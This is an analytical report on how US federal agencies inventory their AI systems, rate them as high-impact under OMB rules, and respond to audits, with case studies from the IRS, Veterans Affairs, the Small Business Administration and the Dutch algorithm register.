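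The total leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that the administration launched in 2025. Wirtschafter lists the DOGE omission among the limits of the data. It is a notable gap for anyone who expects headquarters to know which systems exist, since DOGE worked from the top of the government.

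The sources don't agree on how many agencies took part, either. Government Executive counted 56 and Brookings 41. The difference may come from agencies that filed an inventory but had no individual uses to report. One example is the US International Trade Commission, a small agency that investigates trade disputes. Its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) contains only common office tasks, such as drafting documents and sorting email with Microsoft's Copilot. For each task, it gives the product name and a range for the number of users.

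That short form is reasonable for a small office, but it records much less about a large one. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had deployed at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. One line on the form can cover thousands of people using a chatbot in ways the chief AI officer doesn't know about. The rule that a high-impact use needs its own entry helps only if somebody notices that an employee has started using the chatbot for such a purpose.

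### Two growth rates and one space agency

Government Executive reported that the inventory had grown by 105% since 2024, while FedScoop reported nearly 70% and Brookings 69%. All three used the same total for 2025, but there are two totals for 2024. *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), a January 2025 announcement by the government's chief information officer at the time, reported "more than 1,700" uses from 37 agencies, which fits the 1,757 that Government Executive used. The Council on Foreign Relations counted more than 2,100 uses in the same repository, and Brookings's percentages imply about 2,130. The file seems to have grown after the first announcement, most likely because some agencies submitted late.

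| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2024 count (Government Executive) | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Later 2024 count (FedScoop and Brookings) | about 2,130 | 3,611 | about 70% |
| Later 2024 count, with NASA taken out of both years | about 2,110 | 3,186 | about 51% |

NASA had one of the two longest AI inventories for fiscal year 2022, according to GAO. Its list later fell to 18 uses, then grew in one year to 425, the second-longest. NASA spokeswoman Jennifer Dooren told FedScoop that there had been no major change in the agency's strategy or actual use of AI. NASA had started to include research and development projects that it had not reported before, in response to new reporting requirements and feedback on its 2024 submission.

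The Energy Department's list has fluctuated similarly. It grew in 2023, which the department attributed to a clearer definition of research, shrank the next year, and then more than quadrupled to 340 entries in 2025. Two officials could easily apply OMB's research exemption differently to the same project.

These swings make the growth of the inventory a poor measure of whether headquarters is getting better at finding systems. They also matter less for safety than they appear to. A NASA research project that never leaves the laboratory is unlikely to hurt anyone, so adding 400 of them to the list matters less to a reviewer concerned with unsafe deployments than leaving out one tool that affects tax investigations.

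Following a single system from year to year is also hard. Some agencies don't keep permanent identification numbers for their AI uses, so Wirtschafter had to match entries by agency and name. She could match a little more than 1,000 entries between 2024 and 2025, leaving around half of the 2024 entries unmatched. An outsider cannot tell whether an agency shut those systems down, renamed them or stopped reporting them. Among the systems that were listed, more than 85% of the high-impact uses in full deployment lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires.

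### The first audit and what Agriculture did next

GAO made the first broad check of the inventories in December 2023, using the lists for fiscal year 2022. Twenty of the 23 civilian agencies it examined reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and the other three reported none. Agencies were using AI in only about 200 of those cases. Fifteen of the 20 inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Some lacked required information, such as the stage a project had reached, and two contained uses that the agencies later decided were not AI.

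The requirement was still new then, and GAO was mostly checking the entries that agencies had submitted rather than looking for systems they had left out. The Department of Homeland Security sent GAO its 2023 inventory to show that it had fixed the problems, but GAO found that gaps remained. The Department of Agriculture agreed to improve its inventory. In March 2024, it told GAO that it had reviewed its process for compiling the list and had begun making changes, which it expected to finish by December 1, 2024.

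The USDA Office of Inspector General then examined the department's 2024 inventory, which should have benefited from those changes. The department had appointed a CAIO, written a compliance plan and released an AI strategy. It had also published an inventory every year, as OMB requires, and the inspectors marked that requirement as met even though they could not verify a list built on yearly self-reports. A department can meet the requirement by publishing whatever its components send in. Appointing a CAIO did not change how the department found out about its AI.

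The Department of Agriculture's AI inventory, built from system owners' reports, included 73 AI uses that had started without a security approval called an authorization to operate (ATO). None of them were in the security database where the department's central IT office records approved systems. Supporters of a central office would expect its records to include uses that owners had failed to report. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the IT office had not applied its own ATO rule to AI and so had not carried out the check that might have found these uses.

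The eight uses without documented reviews were on the list, so being listed did not guarantee a review either. The inspectors chose those eight by judgment, so the result can't be used to estimate how often reviews were missing across the rest of the list, but a reviewer reading the inventory should have examined these cases first.

The Department of Agriculture plans to use a checklist for IT purchases to confirm that each new AI use is in the inventory and has an impact rating, with a target date of June 30, 2026. It also promised a process, due at the end of 2026, for spotting AI added to systems that already have an authorization to operate. This process matters more for vendor updates, because nobody files a purchase request when a supplier adds a chatbot to software the department already owns. Neither measure would find an employee using a free chatbot in a web browser.

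### Late and missing entries at the IRS

GAO's audit of the IRS gives the best measure of how late AI uses reach an inventory. The IRS first published an inventory in August 2022. GAO found 43 AI uses that had begun before that date but reached the internal list only in 2023 or later. Staff added another 27 several months after they began, and 11 took one to two years or longer. One late addition looks for possible insider threats among users of IRS computer systems. Work on it started in November 2022, and staff added it to the inventory in June 2025, 31 months later.

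Some of this delay comes from starting a new list. The IRS created its internal inventory after the August 2022 publication, so the 43 partly reflect a backlog. Officials also blamed changing definitions and the time needed to explain the requirements across the agency. A use that spends its first year in development isn't harming anyone, and 77 of the 126 active uses were still in development in June 2025. But when owners report late, reviewers miss the period when a system is cheapest to change, which is the lesson of the State Department's passport chip.

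In June 2025, the list entirely omitted several contractor-supplied AI tools that the agency's Criminal Investigation unit had for gathering information online to help build criminal cases. The officials responsible told GAO that OMB's 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial tools, and that they might have left the tools out because listing them would have inappropriately revealed information to people outside law enforcement. After reading the clearer 2025 instructions, they planned to submit seven more uses.

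The second explanation fits the view that people leave systems off lists when they would rather avoid scrutiny. Most of the explanations in the audit, though, amount to confusion. Officials told GAO they knew about the governance process but not that it covered AI in their contracts. Officials would also rather admit confusion than concealment to an auditor, so interviews cannot settle how much of the silence was deliberate. To get around the secrecy problem, GAO suggested that the unit put a brief description in the main inventory and keep the details in a separate, restricted one.

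The IRS also left out of its inventory the AI used by ID.me, a company it pays to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. IRS officials said they were unaware that the company was using AI. This example weakens the case for component control, which assumes that the people closest to a system know the most about it. The staff who ran the contract were close to ID.me's service but did not know it used AI. The IRS has since started adding inventory entries for two ID.me uses.

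GAO, an outside auditor, found these omissions by reading documents and questioning officials, and it could draw on its related audits of the IRS. Neither IRS headquarters nor the Treasury Department had found them.

An inventory can also list a system but omit some of its uses. The IRS built one model to help choose tax returns for research audits. Two other business units now use it to choose returns for audits aimed at taxpayers who may not be complying. All three uses share one inventory entry. IRS officials defended the single entry by saying that the three uses have a similar goal. GAO answered that separate entries would show when each use began, what risks it carried and whether it counted as high-impact. GAO has the stronger case, since being picked for a research sample has different consequences for a taxpayer than being picked for suspected noncompliance.

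### Suspending the central reviewers

The IRS changed its AI oversight twice in two years, which is the closest the federal record comes to a before-and-after comparison. Under its May 2024 policy, an AI Assurance Team of specialists from several business units checked the paperwork for each use and recommended whether it was ready. High-risk uses then went to the Data and Analytics Strategic Integration Board, a group of experts from across the agency. In March 2025, the IRS suspended both groups' roles in response to changes in federal AI requirements, leaving each business unit to oversee its own AI. In February 2026, a new policy brought back independent review by specialists, but only for high-impact uses.

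Central review did little to uncover AI systems while it lasted, because reviewers looked only at the uses that business units sent them. Nobody sent them the insider-threat tool or the criminal-case tools in time to get them onto the inventory.

The internal list kept growing after the suspension, with 107 uses in December 2024 and 126 the following June. This increase is not enough for advocates of component control to conclude that people report more freely when a report no longer triggers a review, because some of the new entries were for old projects and the IRS lost many of its AI staff during the same months.

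The staff losses had a clearer effect on the list than the change in policy did. The central AI governance team, which manages the inventory, lost more than three-quarters of its staff and contractor support. It stopped its quality reviews, which involved meeting the owner of each use. It also began to accept entries containing little more than a name, a contact and a business unit, because it considered a partial entry better than none. Partial entries do help reviewers find systems, since they can call the contact, but only if they have time to do so. GAO found 62 entries with at least one quality problem, and more than a quarter of the uses on the list had no stated benefit to the agency.

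The governance team also runs an internal website, the Enterprise AI Front Door, where staff submit ideas for AI projects and the team looks for existing tools they could use instead. The site is informal and the team has struggled to keep up with submissions, but it supports the claim that an office that promotes AI hears about projects early.

Headquarters can also create a gap. In May 2025, Treasury's chief information officer told GAO about plans for a new AI tool to help the IRS modernize its old computer code. He had not consulted the IRS governance team, which could have told him that the inventory already contained two similar projects. An inventory that depends on reports from lower-level staff has no good way of recording projects that senior officials introduce.

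### A Dutch auditor asks everyone directly

In the Netherlands, a direct request from an independent auditor turned up AI systems that were mostly missing from the public register. The government opened its Algorithm Register in 2022. Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's equivalent of GAO, asked 70 government organizations which AI systems they were using or testing, or had tried in the past five years. All 70 replied, declaring 433 systems in total. Only 5% of those were in the register, according to the court's report, *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024).

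The full Dutch-language report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), makes the gap look less serious. The register contained 22 of the 433 systems, but 141 had already ended, 167 were experiments, and only 120 were in use. The register therefore covered at most 18% of the AI in use. Organizations also did not have to register every system. National policy gave them until the end of 2025 to register "impactful" systems, and the European Union's AI Act was to require registration of high-risk systems from 2026. The government gave the same explanation when members of the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, asked why the figure was so low.

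The Dutch figures show how little a register reveals when its rules cover only certain systems, but they do not show that organizations broke those rules. The duty to register a system depends on its risk, so an organization that rates a system as low-risk may also avoid having to register it. The Court's vice-president, Ewout Irrgang, warned that organizations have an incentive to choose the lowest rating. A system can escape notice because of a rating that nobody outside the organization has examined.

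The Court's count has the same weakness as the American inventories because it relied on the organizations' answers without checking them. It also left out AI that civil servants use on their own initiative. One organization said in an interview that there was a realistic chance it would bring in AI through a supplier without knowing it. A few organizations said they were not certain whether they had any systems that EU law was about to ban.

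The register has since grown, from 675 algorithms in January 2025 to 1,000 in September, according to the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). That total includes entries from other levels of government and algorithms that are not AI, so it is not comparable with the 433. The responsible minister declined to make registration a legal duty for now, but asked the government's internal audit service to test how complete the register is. A letter to parliament, Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026), confirms that central government plans, by the end of 2026, to register the algorithms it uses to select people for checks.

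### Searching contracts and networks

If owners fail to report their systems, headquarters can look for them, starting with contracts. About 80% of the AI uses at the IRS involved a contract. Across the government, contractors helped build 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave details, according to Brookings. A perfect search of contracts would thus find most deployed AI but miss the more than a quarter that agencies built entirely themselves.

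Keyword searches can miss AI contracts. IRS procurement officials told GAO that contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants and may never mention AI, though an official who had tried keyword searches thought they were feasible. The pilot search used terms from OMB's guidance, and the procurement staff had not asked the AI governance team to suggest others or review the results. In 2025, the IRS began using contract software that should be able to search the full text of its contracts. The software has AI features and was listed on the inventory. As of May 2025, the procurement office had no plans to use it to look for unlisted AI, although thousands of contract documents remained unexamined. The IRS agreed in 2026 to identify its existing AI contracts, but its procurement office had lost more than 40% of its staff the previous spring, which may slow the work.

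Searching network logs, as the Treasury's tax inspector general recommended to the IRS, would find a different set of tools, such as outside chatbots, which don't appear in contracts. But the logs would probably not reveal AI that a contractor runs on its own computers. An agency that wants to find most of its AI will need to search both contracts and network logs. It will also need the data call, because the owners of in-house models may be the only people who can report them.

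None of these audits compared the results of a contract search or a log review with an inventory, so the argument that central searches find more than self-reports is reasonable but untested. Auditors tend to find an unlisted system when a document or an interview leads them to it, so the number they find depends partly on how hard they look. GAO named tools missing from the IRS inventory and the inspector general at Agriculture named none, but that doesn't mean Agriculture's list is more complete.

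### Estimating what nobody has found

An agency could estimate how many AI systems its inventory misses by borrowing a method ecologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. The data call would be the first catch and a contract search would be the second.

Suppose system owners at an agency report 80 AI systems, and a separate search finds 50, of which the owners had already reported 30. The owners reported 60% of the systems the search found, so they probably reported about 60% of all the agency's systems. The agency would then have about 133 systems (80 ÷ 0.6). The owners and the search together identified 100, which leaves about 33 that nobody has found.

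The estimate depends mainly on the assumption that the two lists miss different things. If both miss chatbots that arrive in software updates, the true total is higher than 133. The method also assumes that owners report purchased systems about as often as those built in-house. Owners at the IRS may report purchased systems less often, since officials there did not realize that the rules covered contracted AI. If so, the estimate is too high. A department could use even a rough figure to decide whether to hire another reviewer or someone to look for systems.

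By March 2026, the Department of Agriculture was exploring a way to identify systems that use AI and flag them in its security database, but it had not set a final date for the work. The flags would give the department a second list to compare with the yearly data call.

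## Who recognizes that a system is dangerous: evidence from risk ratings

A use listed in an AI inventory gets extra checks only if somebody rates it as high-impact. Agencies gave that rating to about one in eight of the uses they reported for 2025, and OMB's minimum practices do not apply to the rest. A mistaken low rating is therefore hard to notice, because the use skips the tests that could have shown the rating was wrong.

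### What "a principal basis" means

When an agency sets aside the presumption that a use on OMB's list is high-impact, it must publish a summary of that decision with the justification, unless the law prevents publication. The CAIO must also show such decisions to OMB on request.

Most of the argument is about whether the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision. An OMB footnote explains that AI can be part of a decision process in a listed area and still fall outside the definition if the decision does not really rest on its output. A person's involvement does not settle the question, so the official has to judge how much the output influences that person.

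How much risk an AI tool poses can be very hard to judge without seeing how people use it. A caseworker might read an AI summary of a 40-page file and then deny a benefit. Even if the summary makes no recommendation, it may determine the outcome by leaving out the one page that favors the applicant. The omission may not matter if the caseworker also reads the file. Whoever rates the tool therefore needs to know whether caseworkers still read the files when they are busy.

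In the 2025 inventories, agencies marked 110 uses as "presumed high-impact but determined not," according to FedScoop. Each belongs to an area on OMB's list, such as law enforcement or benefits, but an official decided that it did not meet the definition of high-impact. Agencies rated about four times as many uses high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies cited the "principal basis" test, and she called the definition "extremely narrow."

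Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks the test makes little technical sense because risky AI usually works by informing a person. She would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer. But her question would also cover many harmless tools. A search engine that finds the regulation a caseworker cites is part of the process, and few people would want an impact assessment for it.

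The definitions in OMB's 2024 memorandum already used the phrase "principal basis", as FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* notes. But the 2024 list of presumed uses covered AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome. In 2025, OMB dropped those words from the list, which Brookings treats as the important change, and added the "principal basis" test. An official who thinks a tool merely informs people can now conclude that the presumption never applied and that there is nothing to explain to the CAIO. The 110 marked uses are the ones where somebody recorded a decision, and nobody knows how many officials skipped that step.

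OMB's description of AI risk is broader than its test for high-impact AI. Elsewhere in the memorandum, it writes that risks can arise when AI "merely informs" a decision or "silently declines to take an action." An agency can recognize both dangers in a tool and still properly rate it as not high-impact.

The new wording seems to have changed fewer ratings than its critics might expect. Of the uses with the stricter 2024 labels that Wirtschafter could match by name to 2025 entries, 175 became high-impact and 32 lost their special status. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The downgraded uses include tools that sort incoming threats at FBI field offices, where a low ranking could leave a real threat unread for longer. Eight uses gained special status,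 including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

### Two ratings for the same job at Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) applied the high-impact label to 59% of the uses in its 2025 inventory, so it does not generally avoid the label. According to Government Executive (2026), the labeled uses include a voice assistant for call centers and a use called "Summarization of Clinical Data."

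VA had also cleared two general chat tools, the department-built VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for work with patients' health information. Neither received a high-impact rating. VA did give that rating to Ambient AI Scribe, a pilot tool that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note for the patient's record. The rating came with testing before deployment, an impact assessment and monitoring.

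VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), published on June 11, describes an app that two employees created for sharing prompts, the instructions that users type into a chat tool. The inspectors found 135 prompts in the app and classified 79 as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarizing patient care. Most of the clinical prompts therefore did much the same job as the scribe, but without its safeguards.

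The sample has limits. People who share prompts are probably keener on AI than their colleagues, and VA could not measure how widely clinicians used the tools. The inspectors did not report that the tools had harmed any patient. But a tool's risk rating depends on what people use it for, and the 79 clinical prompts show that some staff were using these tools to write medical records.

VA's AI leaders told the inspectors that the chat tools were like search engines and that users were responsible for what they did with them. One leader pointed out that the tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions." The inspector general rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text, such as a draft record entry. The leaders' argument would also apply to the scribe, since a clinician can correct its drafts just as easily as VA GPT's. If responsible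 users were a sufficient safeguard, the scribe would not have needed its rating.

Serious errors in AI-drafted clinical notes are easy to overlook. The inspector general cited a study by Elham Asgari and colleagues in which AI made up 1.5% of the content of the notes it drafted, and 44% of those fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody had caught them. If these rates apply to sentences and errors are independent, a 30-sentence note has a little under a one-in-five chance of containing a serious fabrication. The study did not test VA's tools, and VA could not have said whether they do better or worse.

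Both VA headquarters and the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the component that runs VA's hospitals and clinics, missed the risk. VHA had its own AI office, the National AI Institute, with a staff of three. The department's chief AI officer had a separate small team in the central IT office. VA OIG's January warning memo, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the relationship between the two as an "informal collaboration."

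The CAIO's central team could have seen the problem on its own Microsoft Teams site, which hosted the prompt-sharing app and had 10,997 active users over 90 days. The team and the institute gave presentations, wrote tips on prompting and stored unvetted prompt libraries. They were helping clinicians use the tools for medical notes while the department rated the tools on the assumption that they were not clinical.

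Local control did no better. Staff in the health administration's program offices and hospitals could develop or buy AI without anyone's formal approval, though they could consult the two AI teams. The health administration's National Center for Patient Safety had the right expertise, but the AI leaders did not coordinate with it when they introduced the chat tools. The center's AI lead told VA OIG that patient safety staff should be involved "even for awareness." The lead had met only once with the Digital Health Office about AI, and further attempts to connect did not lead to a joint group.

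Error reports would not have corrected the rating either. VA staff record medical errors and near misses in a system that receives about 180,000 reports a year. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system had no category for AI and VA could not identify records that AI had helped write. A patient safety manager might record a wrong dose as a medication error without learning that a chat tool had drafted the note. The patient safety center had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the list of causes, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had not decided.

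OMB's policy seems to have influenced VA's choices. One AI leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." The inspector general agreed that this view was consistent with M-25-21, but noted that the memorandum also calls for safeguards proportionate to the expected risk. Leaders had prioritized quick access to the tools over safeguards they considered impractical.

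In response to the January memo, the AI leaders gave the patient safety center a seat on the health administration's AI assessment subcommittee. The center began working with the Defense Health Agency to add an AI category to the reporting system and planned to teach staff to recognize AI-related errors. The ratings, however, had not changed by June. The health administration promised rules for clinical use, including testing, monitoring and penalties for misuse, with a target of April 2027, 15 months after the warning. Meanwhile, it reported that Copilot Chat could now search the web, which it could not do during the review.

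The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents for the review. They said this use was not high-impact because they did not rely on AI as the principal basis for decisions, and that they had checked its output against the sources. This is a reasonable application of OMB's test. The same product can deserve different ratings in an audit office and in a clinic, so reviewers learn little from a single department-wide rating for a chat tool.

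### A fraud tool that was not on the list

The Small Business Administration (SBA) published no AI inventories for 2021 through 2024, MeriTalk reported. It posted its first in March 2026, listing seven uses that officials said were far from full implementation. According to FedScoop, the agency had used AI since at least 2021, when it deployed a machine-learning tool to prevent fraud in its pandemic loan programs. It has since discontinued that tool.

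In January 2026, SBA signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir, a data-analysis company, for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. SBA's inspector general found that the pilot was missing from the inventory, FedScoop reported in September. Timing may partly explain the omission, because the inventory covered 2025 and the contract came a few weeks later. The inspector general also believed that the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact. SBA managers said it did not, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

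OMB's list of presumed uses includes detecting fraudulent use of government services. The managers may have reasoned that a flag only starts an inquiry and that a person decides what happens next. SBA (2026) similarly describes the software as a way to find anomalies and speed up investigative leads. But SBA has not published the managers' reasons, and the entry where it would normally give them does not exist.

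A false flag could seriously harm a borrower. SBA says it has suspended more than 150,000 pandemic borrowers in five states, which bars them from future small business and disaster loans, and has referred more than 560,000 suspected cases to the Treasury for collection. SBA does not say that Palantir's software picked out any of these people, so the numbers don't measure the tool's accuracy. Still, an agency that suspends 112,000 borrowers in California alone is unlikely to have spent long on each file. If staff review software flags at that speed, the flags will be a principal basis for suspensions, even when a person signs them. GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting* warns of a similar problem in fraud checks on research grants, where AI trained on poor or skewed data could flag legitimate activity.

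Calling the project a pilot would not have resolved the disagreement. OMB exempts some pilots from the minimum practices, but agencies must still list them. In July 2026, SBA announced that it was formalizing the pilot as part of a new phase of its fraud work, so it would have difficulty claiming the exemption after that, if it ever applied.

SBA had not convened its AI governance board and had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The managers closest to the tool judged its risk themselves, and the first known second opinion came from the inspector general, eight months after the contract. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create a process for identifying high-impact uses.

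### Labels that changed

Several agencies revised their ratings around April 3, 2026, the deadline for having the minimum practices in place. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* compared the inventories from before and after that date. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published its update in July, which FedScoop covered in *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

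| Agency or component | AI use | Change in rating | Reason given in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory | High-impact to not high-impact | None; no reply to FedScoop |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Records management system | High-impact to not high-impact | None specific to the system |
| Customs and Border Protection (CBP) | Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity | High-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" | None |
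| US Citizenship and Immigration Services | Consular Consolidated Database | High-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not" | Works as an advanced search of visa applicant data, not as a principal basis for decisions |
| Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | Answer Engine, a screening tool | Raised to high-impact | None, but the entry describes safeguards |

Some of the downgrades may well be right, because an office assistant that drafts emails at a laboratory probably should not need an appeals process. FedScoop reported that Energy also had a High-Impact AI Working Group for such questions. But VA's experience shows that a Copilot tool can become a clinical tool when clinicians use it as one, and Energy's inventory does not show whether anyone checked how the laboratory's staff used theirs.

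An EPA spokesperson said the agency was coordinating across its offices to confirm the status of its AI uses, which could describe either a careful review or a hurried one. After the update, National Law Review found that two of the 82 items had the high-impact label, one deployed and one not yet deployed.

CBP's change is the most worrying of these. The agency had already filled in the sections on safeguards for its traveler identity tool, and it erased them when it lowered the rating. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it." CBP may have good reasons for the change, though OMB expected it to publish them, and it may still follow the safeguards. Without those sections, nobody outside DHS can check either possibility, and a future reviewer inside DHS who starts from the inventory will have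 less information.

Bowman called a written justification the minimum for every downgrade. Critics can at least dispute the justification for downgrading the consular database, which is not entirely convincing. Immigration officers use the database when screening visa applications, and its face recognition helps them detect fraud. If a search returns the wrong face, it can matter a great deal to the applicant, depending on what the officer does next.

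The timing of the downgrades is awkward because each change of label removed duties that had just become due. But nobody has shown that agencies lowered ratings to escape the deadline. The deadline may have forced them to look closely at some systems for the first time.

### Two high-impact uses at Health and Human Services

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed nearly 450 AI uses for 2025, more than any other agency, and rated two of them high-impact. It marked another 13 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. The Department of Homeland Security rated 23% of its uses high-impact, and the Justice Department rated 36% of its uses high-impact.

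A low count of high-impact uses does not prove that the ratings are wrong. NASA rated only one use high-impact and explained that most of its AI is still in research. It had first identified three uses as potentially high-impact but decided after assessing them that they did not qualify. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions, so its low count has no comparable explanation.

One HHS use shows how the "principal basis" test works in practice. The Office of Refugee Resettlement, which cares for children who arrive without a parent, uses a Palantir system to process information about families that border officials have separated. The officials send details about a parent as a block of text, sometimes with required facts missing. The system extracts the facts and checks whether the record is complete. HHS labeled the system safety-impacting in 2024, but for 2025 it wrote that the system was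 "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and was not a principal basis for decisions.

That description may be accurate, since the tool does not decide where a child goes. But if it wrongly marks a record as complete, staff have less reason to ask border officials for the missing details, and a parent may be harder to find. OMB described a similar case, in which AI silently takes no action. The office used to track the information by hand and inconsistently, so the tool could easily be an improvement and still need monitoring.

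The Health Resources and Services Administration, another HHS component, is developing a tool to make "the first cut at scoring" essays from applicants for health care scholarships. HHS labeled the project rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 but did not even mark it as presumed high-impact in 2025. A low first score could easily decide whether a student gets a scholarship. The tool is not yet in use, so the component can still change the rating.

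Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the justifications agencies publish are only two sentences long. He asked whether HHS was reading the definition faithfully or using it to avoid safeguards, but justifications that short don't give enough information to tell.

### One reading for every agency

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told every agency how it would apply the test to hiring. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) lists four uses that are generally not high-impact:

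- drafting job announcements and related documents;
- helping officials evaluate applicants, for example by summarizing résumés;
- checking a file for missing paperwork before a job offer;
- analyzing completed hiring in aggregate.

OPM consulted OMB in developing its views, but they are not official OMB determinations. Each agency must still make its own determination and document it for the CAIO.

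OPM's reasoning is more careful than most of the reasoning in agencies' inventories. OPM asks what justifies a decision, and an official's signature is not enough. The AI can locate and summarize an applicant's documents, but the official has to review the underlying record and be able to reach the same result from it. If officials simply approve the AI's output, the use is high-impact, even if the paperwork describes a human review. A use is also high-impact if a tool scores applicants in a way that nobody can trace to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers.

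By this standard, HHS would have had to explain how staff check the essay scores, but OPM's guidance covers only federal hiring, not scholarships.

OPM's conditions work against its goal of having agencies hire within 80 days on average. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* puts the current average at 87. An official who reads every application in full saves little time from a summary. The offices with the most applicants have the strongest reason to skim, and once they skim, the tool is high-impact by OPM's own reasoning. A supervisor might not notice the change, since the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had done so missed more defects while appearing to check thoroughly.

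OPM anticipated some of this. It tells agencies to check the accuracy of résumé screening by sampling, especially for applicants the tool would remove. Its model form also commits an agency to revisiting the rating if audits show that the human review is not working. These are good precautions, but an agency that follows them has to monitor the tool to know that it does not need the monitoring that comes with a high-impact rating.

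Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, reports that Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but objected to the treatment of applicant evaluation. He argued that a tool that summarizes candidates and makes recommendations about them can greatly affect who gets a job, and that agencies could now use one without the minimum practices. Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, thought agencies had been "overly cautious" in assuming that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact.

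Starr's complaint bears on the case for a central office because, in hiring, agencies were rating their tools high and the central authority told them to rate lower. Supporters of a central office expect components to rate their own tools too low and headquarters to correct them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, had labeled its AI résumé screener high-impact before it retired the tool. A single central interpretation saves dozens of agencies from repeating the same analysis and gives applicants more equal treatment. If that interpretation is too lenient, however, the error reaches every agency that copies the model form. A CAIO who disagrees can still insist on the stricter rating, because OMB's memorandum takes precedence over OPM's advice.

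### Knowing the tool and being free to judge it

Inspectors general caught the problems at VA and SBA. At HHS and DHS, reporters and policy analysts raised doubts using only what the departments had published, and nobody with access to the systems has publicly resolved them. DHS did raise the rating of TSA's screening tool but gave no reason, so it is unclear whether TSA or DHS headquarters noticed the problem.

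The public record favors outsiders because auditors publish their findings, while a CAIO can overrule a component in an email the public never sees. Headquarters may have corrected many ratings that nobody has written about. But no published account of these cases describes a CAIO using the power to overturn a low rating, and at VA the CAIO's team missed the same problem as everyone else.

The VA case partly supports the advocates of component control. The evidence of danger was local, in the instructions that clinicians typed, and no reviewer could have found it in the inventory. But having that evidence was not enough. The central team hosted the prompts, the hospital staff wrote them, and both groups wanted the tools to succeed. The patient safety center had reason to worry but little influence. The inspectors probably knew less about the tools than any of these groups, but they read the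 prompts, compared them with the scribe, and had no stake in how many employees used AI.

The case at SBA is less certain, because the managers may know something about how staff check Palantir's flags that would justify their rating. An inspector general with no stake in the project can point to OMB's list, but the list doesn't show what happens between a flag and a suspension. SBA needs the managers to describe that process and someone else to decide whether it justifies the rating.

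OMB's independent reviewer first gets involved at the impact assessment, which an agency writes only after it has rated a use high-impact. A low rating therefore gets no independent review unless the CAIO chooses to question it. An agency could change that with little effort by asking someone outside the program to review each decision to set aside the presumption that a use is high-impact, and to talk to the people who use the tool. HHS would have 13 such decisions to review. The essay-scoring tool would not be among them, because HHS never recorded it as presumed high-impact.

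## Who can stop a system: the April 2026 deadline and Homeland Security

If a system that an agency has rated high-impact fails the checks, someone has to be willing to turn it off. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to bring these systems up to the minimum practices or stop using them. The deadline applied to systems that were already running and that staff relied on, so it is a good test of who inside an agency can shut one down.

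### What agencies did by April 3

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to comply and looked at the AI inventories they had posted.

| Agency | Its own account | Its updated inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or discontinued any use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that scrubs personal information |
| NASA | Removed uses that fell short and put guardrails on its one high-impact use | For that use, monitoring plans unfinished and independent review incomplete |
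| Veterans Affairs | Complied | Compliance fields filled in for 90 deployed uses; four others withdrawn |
| State | Decommissioned nothing | One high-impact pilot retired; no appeal process listed for the other two uses |
| General Services Administration | Has not had to end any use | No risk ratings |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Still confirming the status of its uses | One deployed high-impact use short of the requirements |
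| Energy | No reply | Both deployed high-impact uses relabeled |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No reply | No update |

VA provides the best evidence that a deadline can stop systems. Its 90 deployed high-impact uses include software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them. If those 94 were all the high-impact systems VA had in use, it withdrew about 4% of them. FedScoop did not identify the four or report who made the decision, so VA may have withdrawn them because they were unsafe, little used, or not worth the paperwork to their owners. The 90 exclude the chat tools that clinicians used to draft medical notes, because VA had never rated those tools high-impact.

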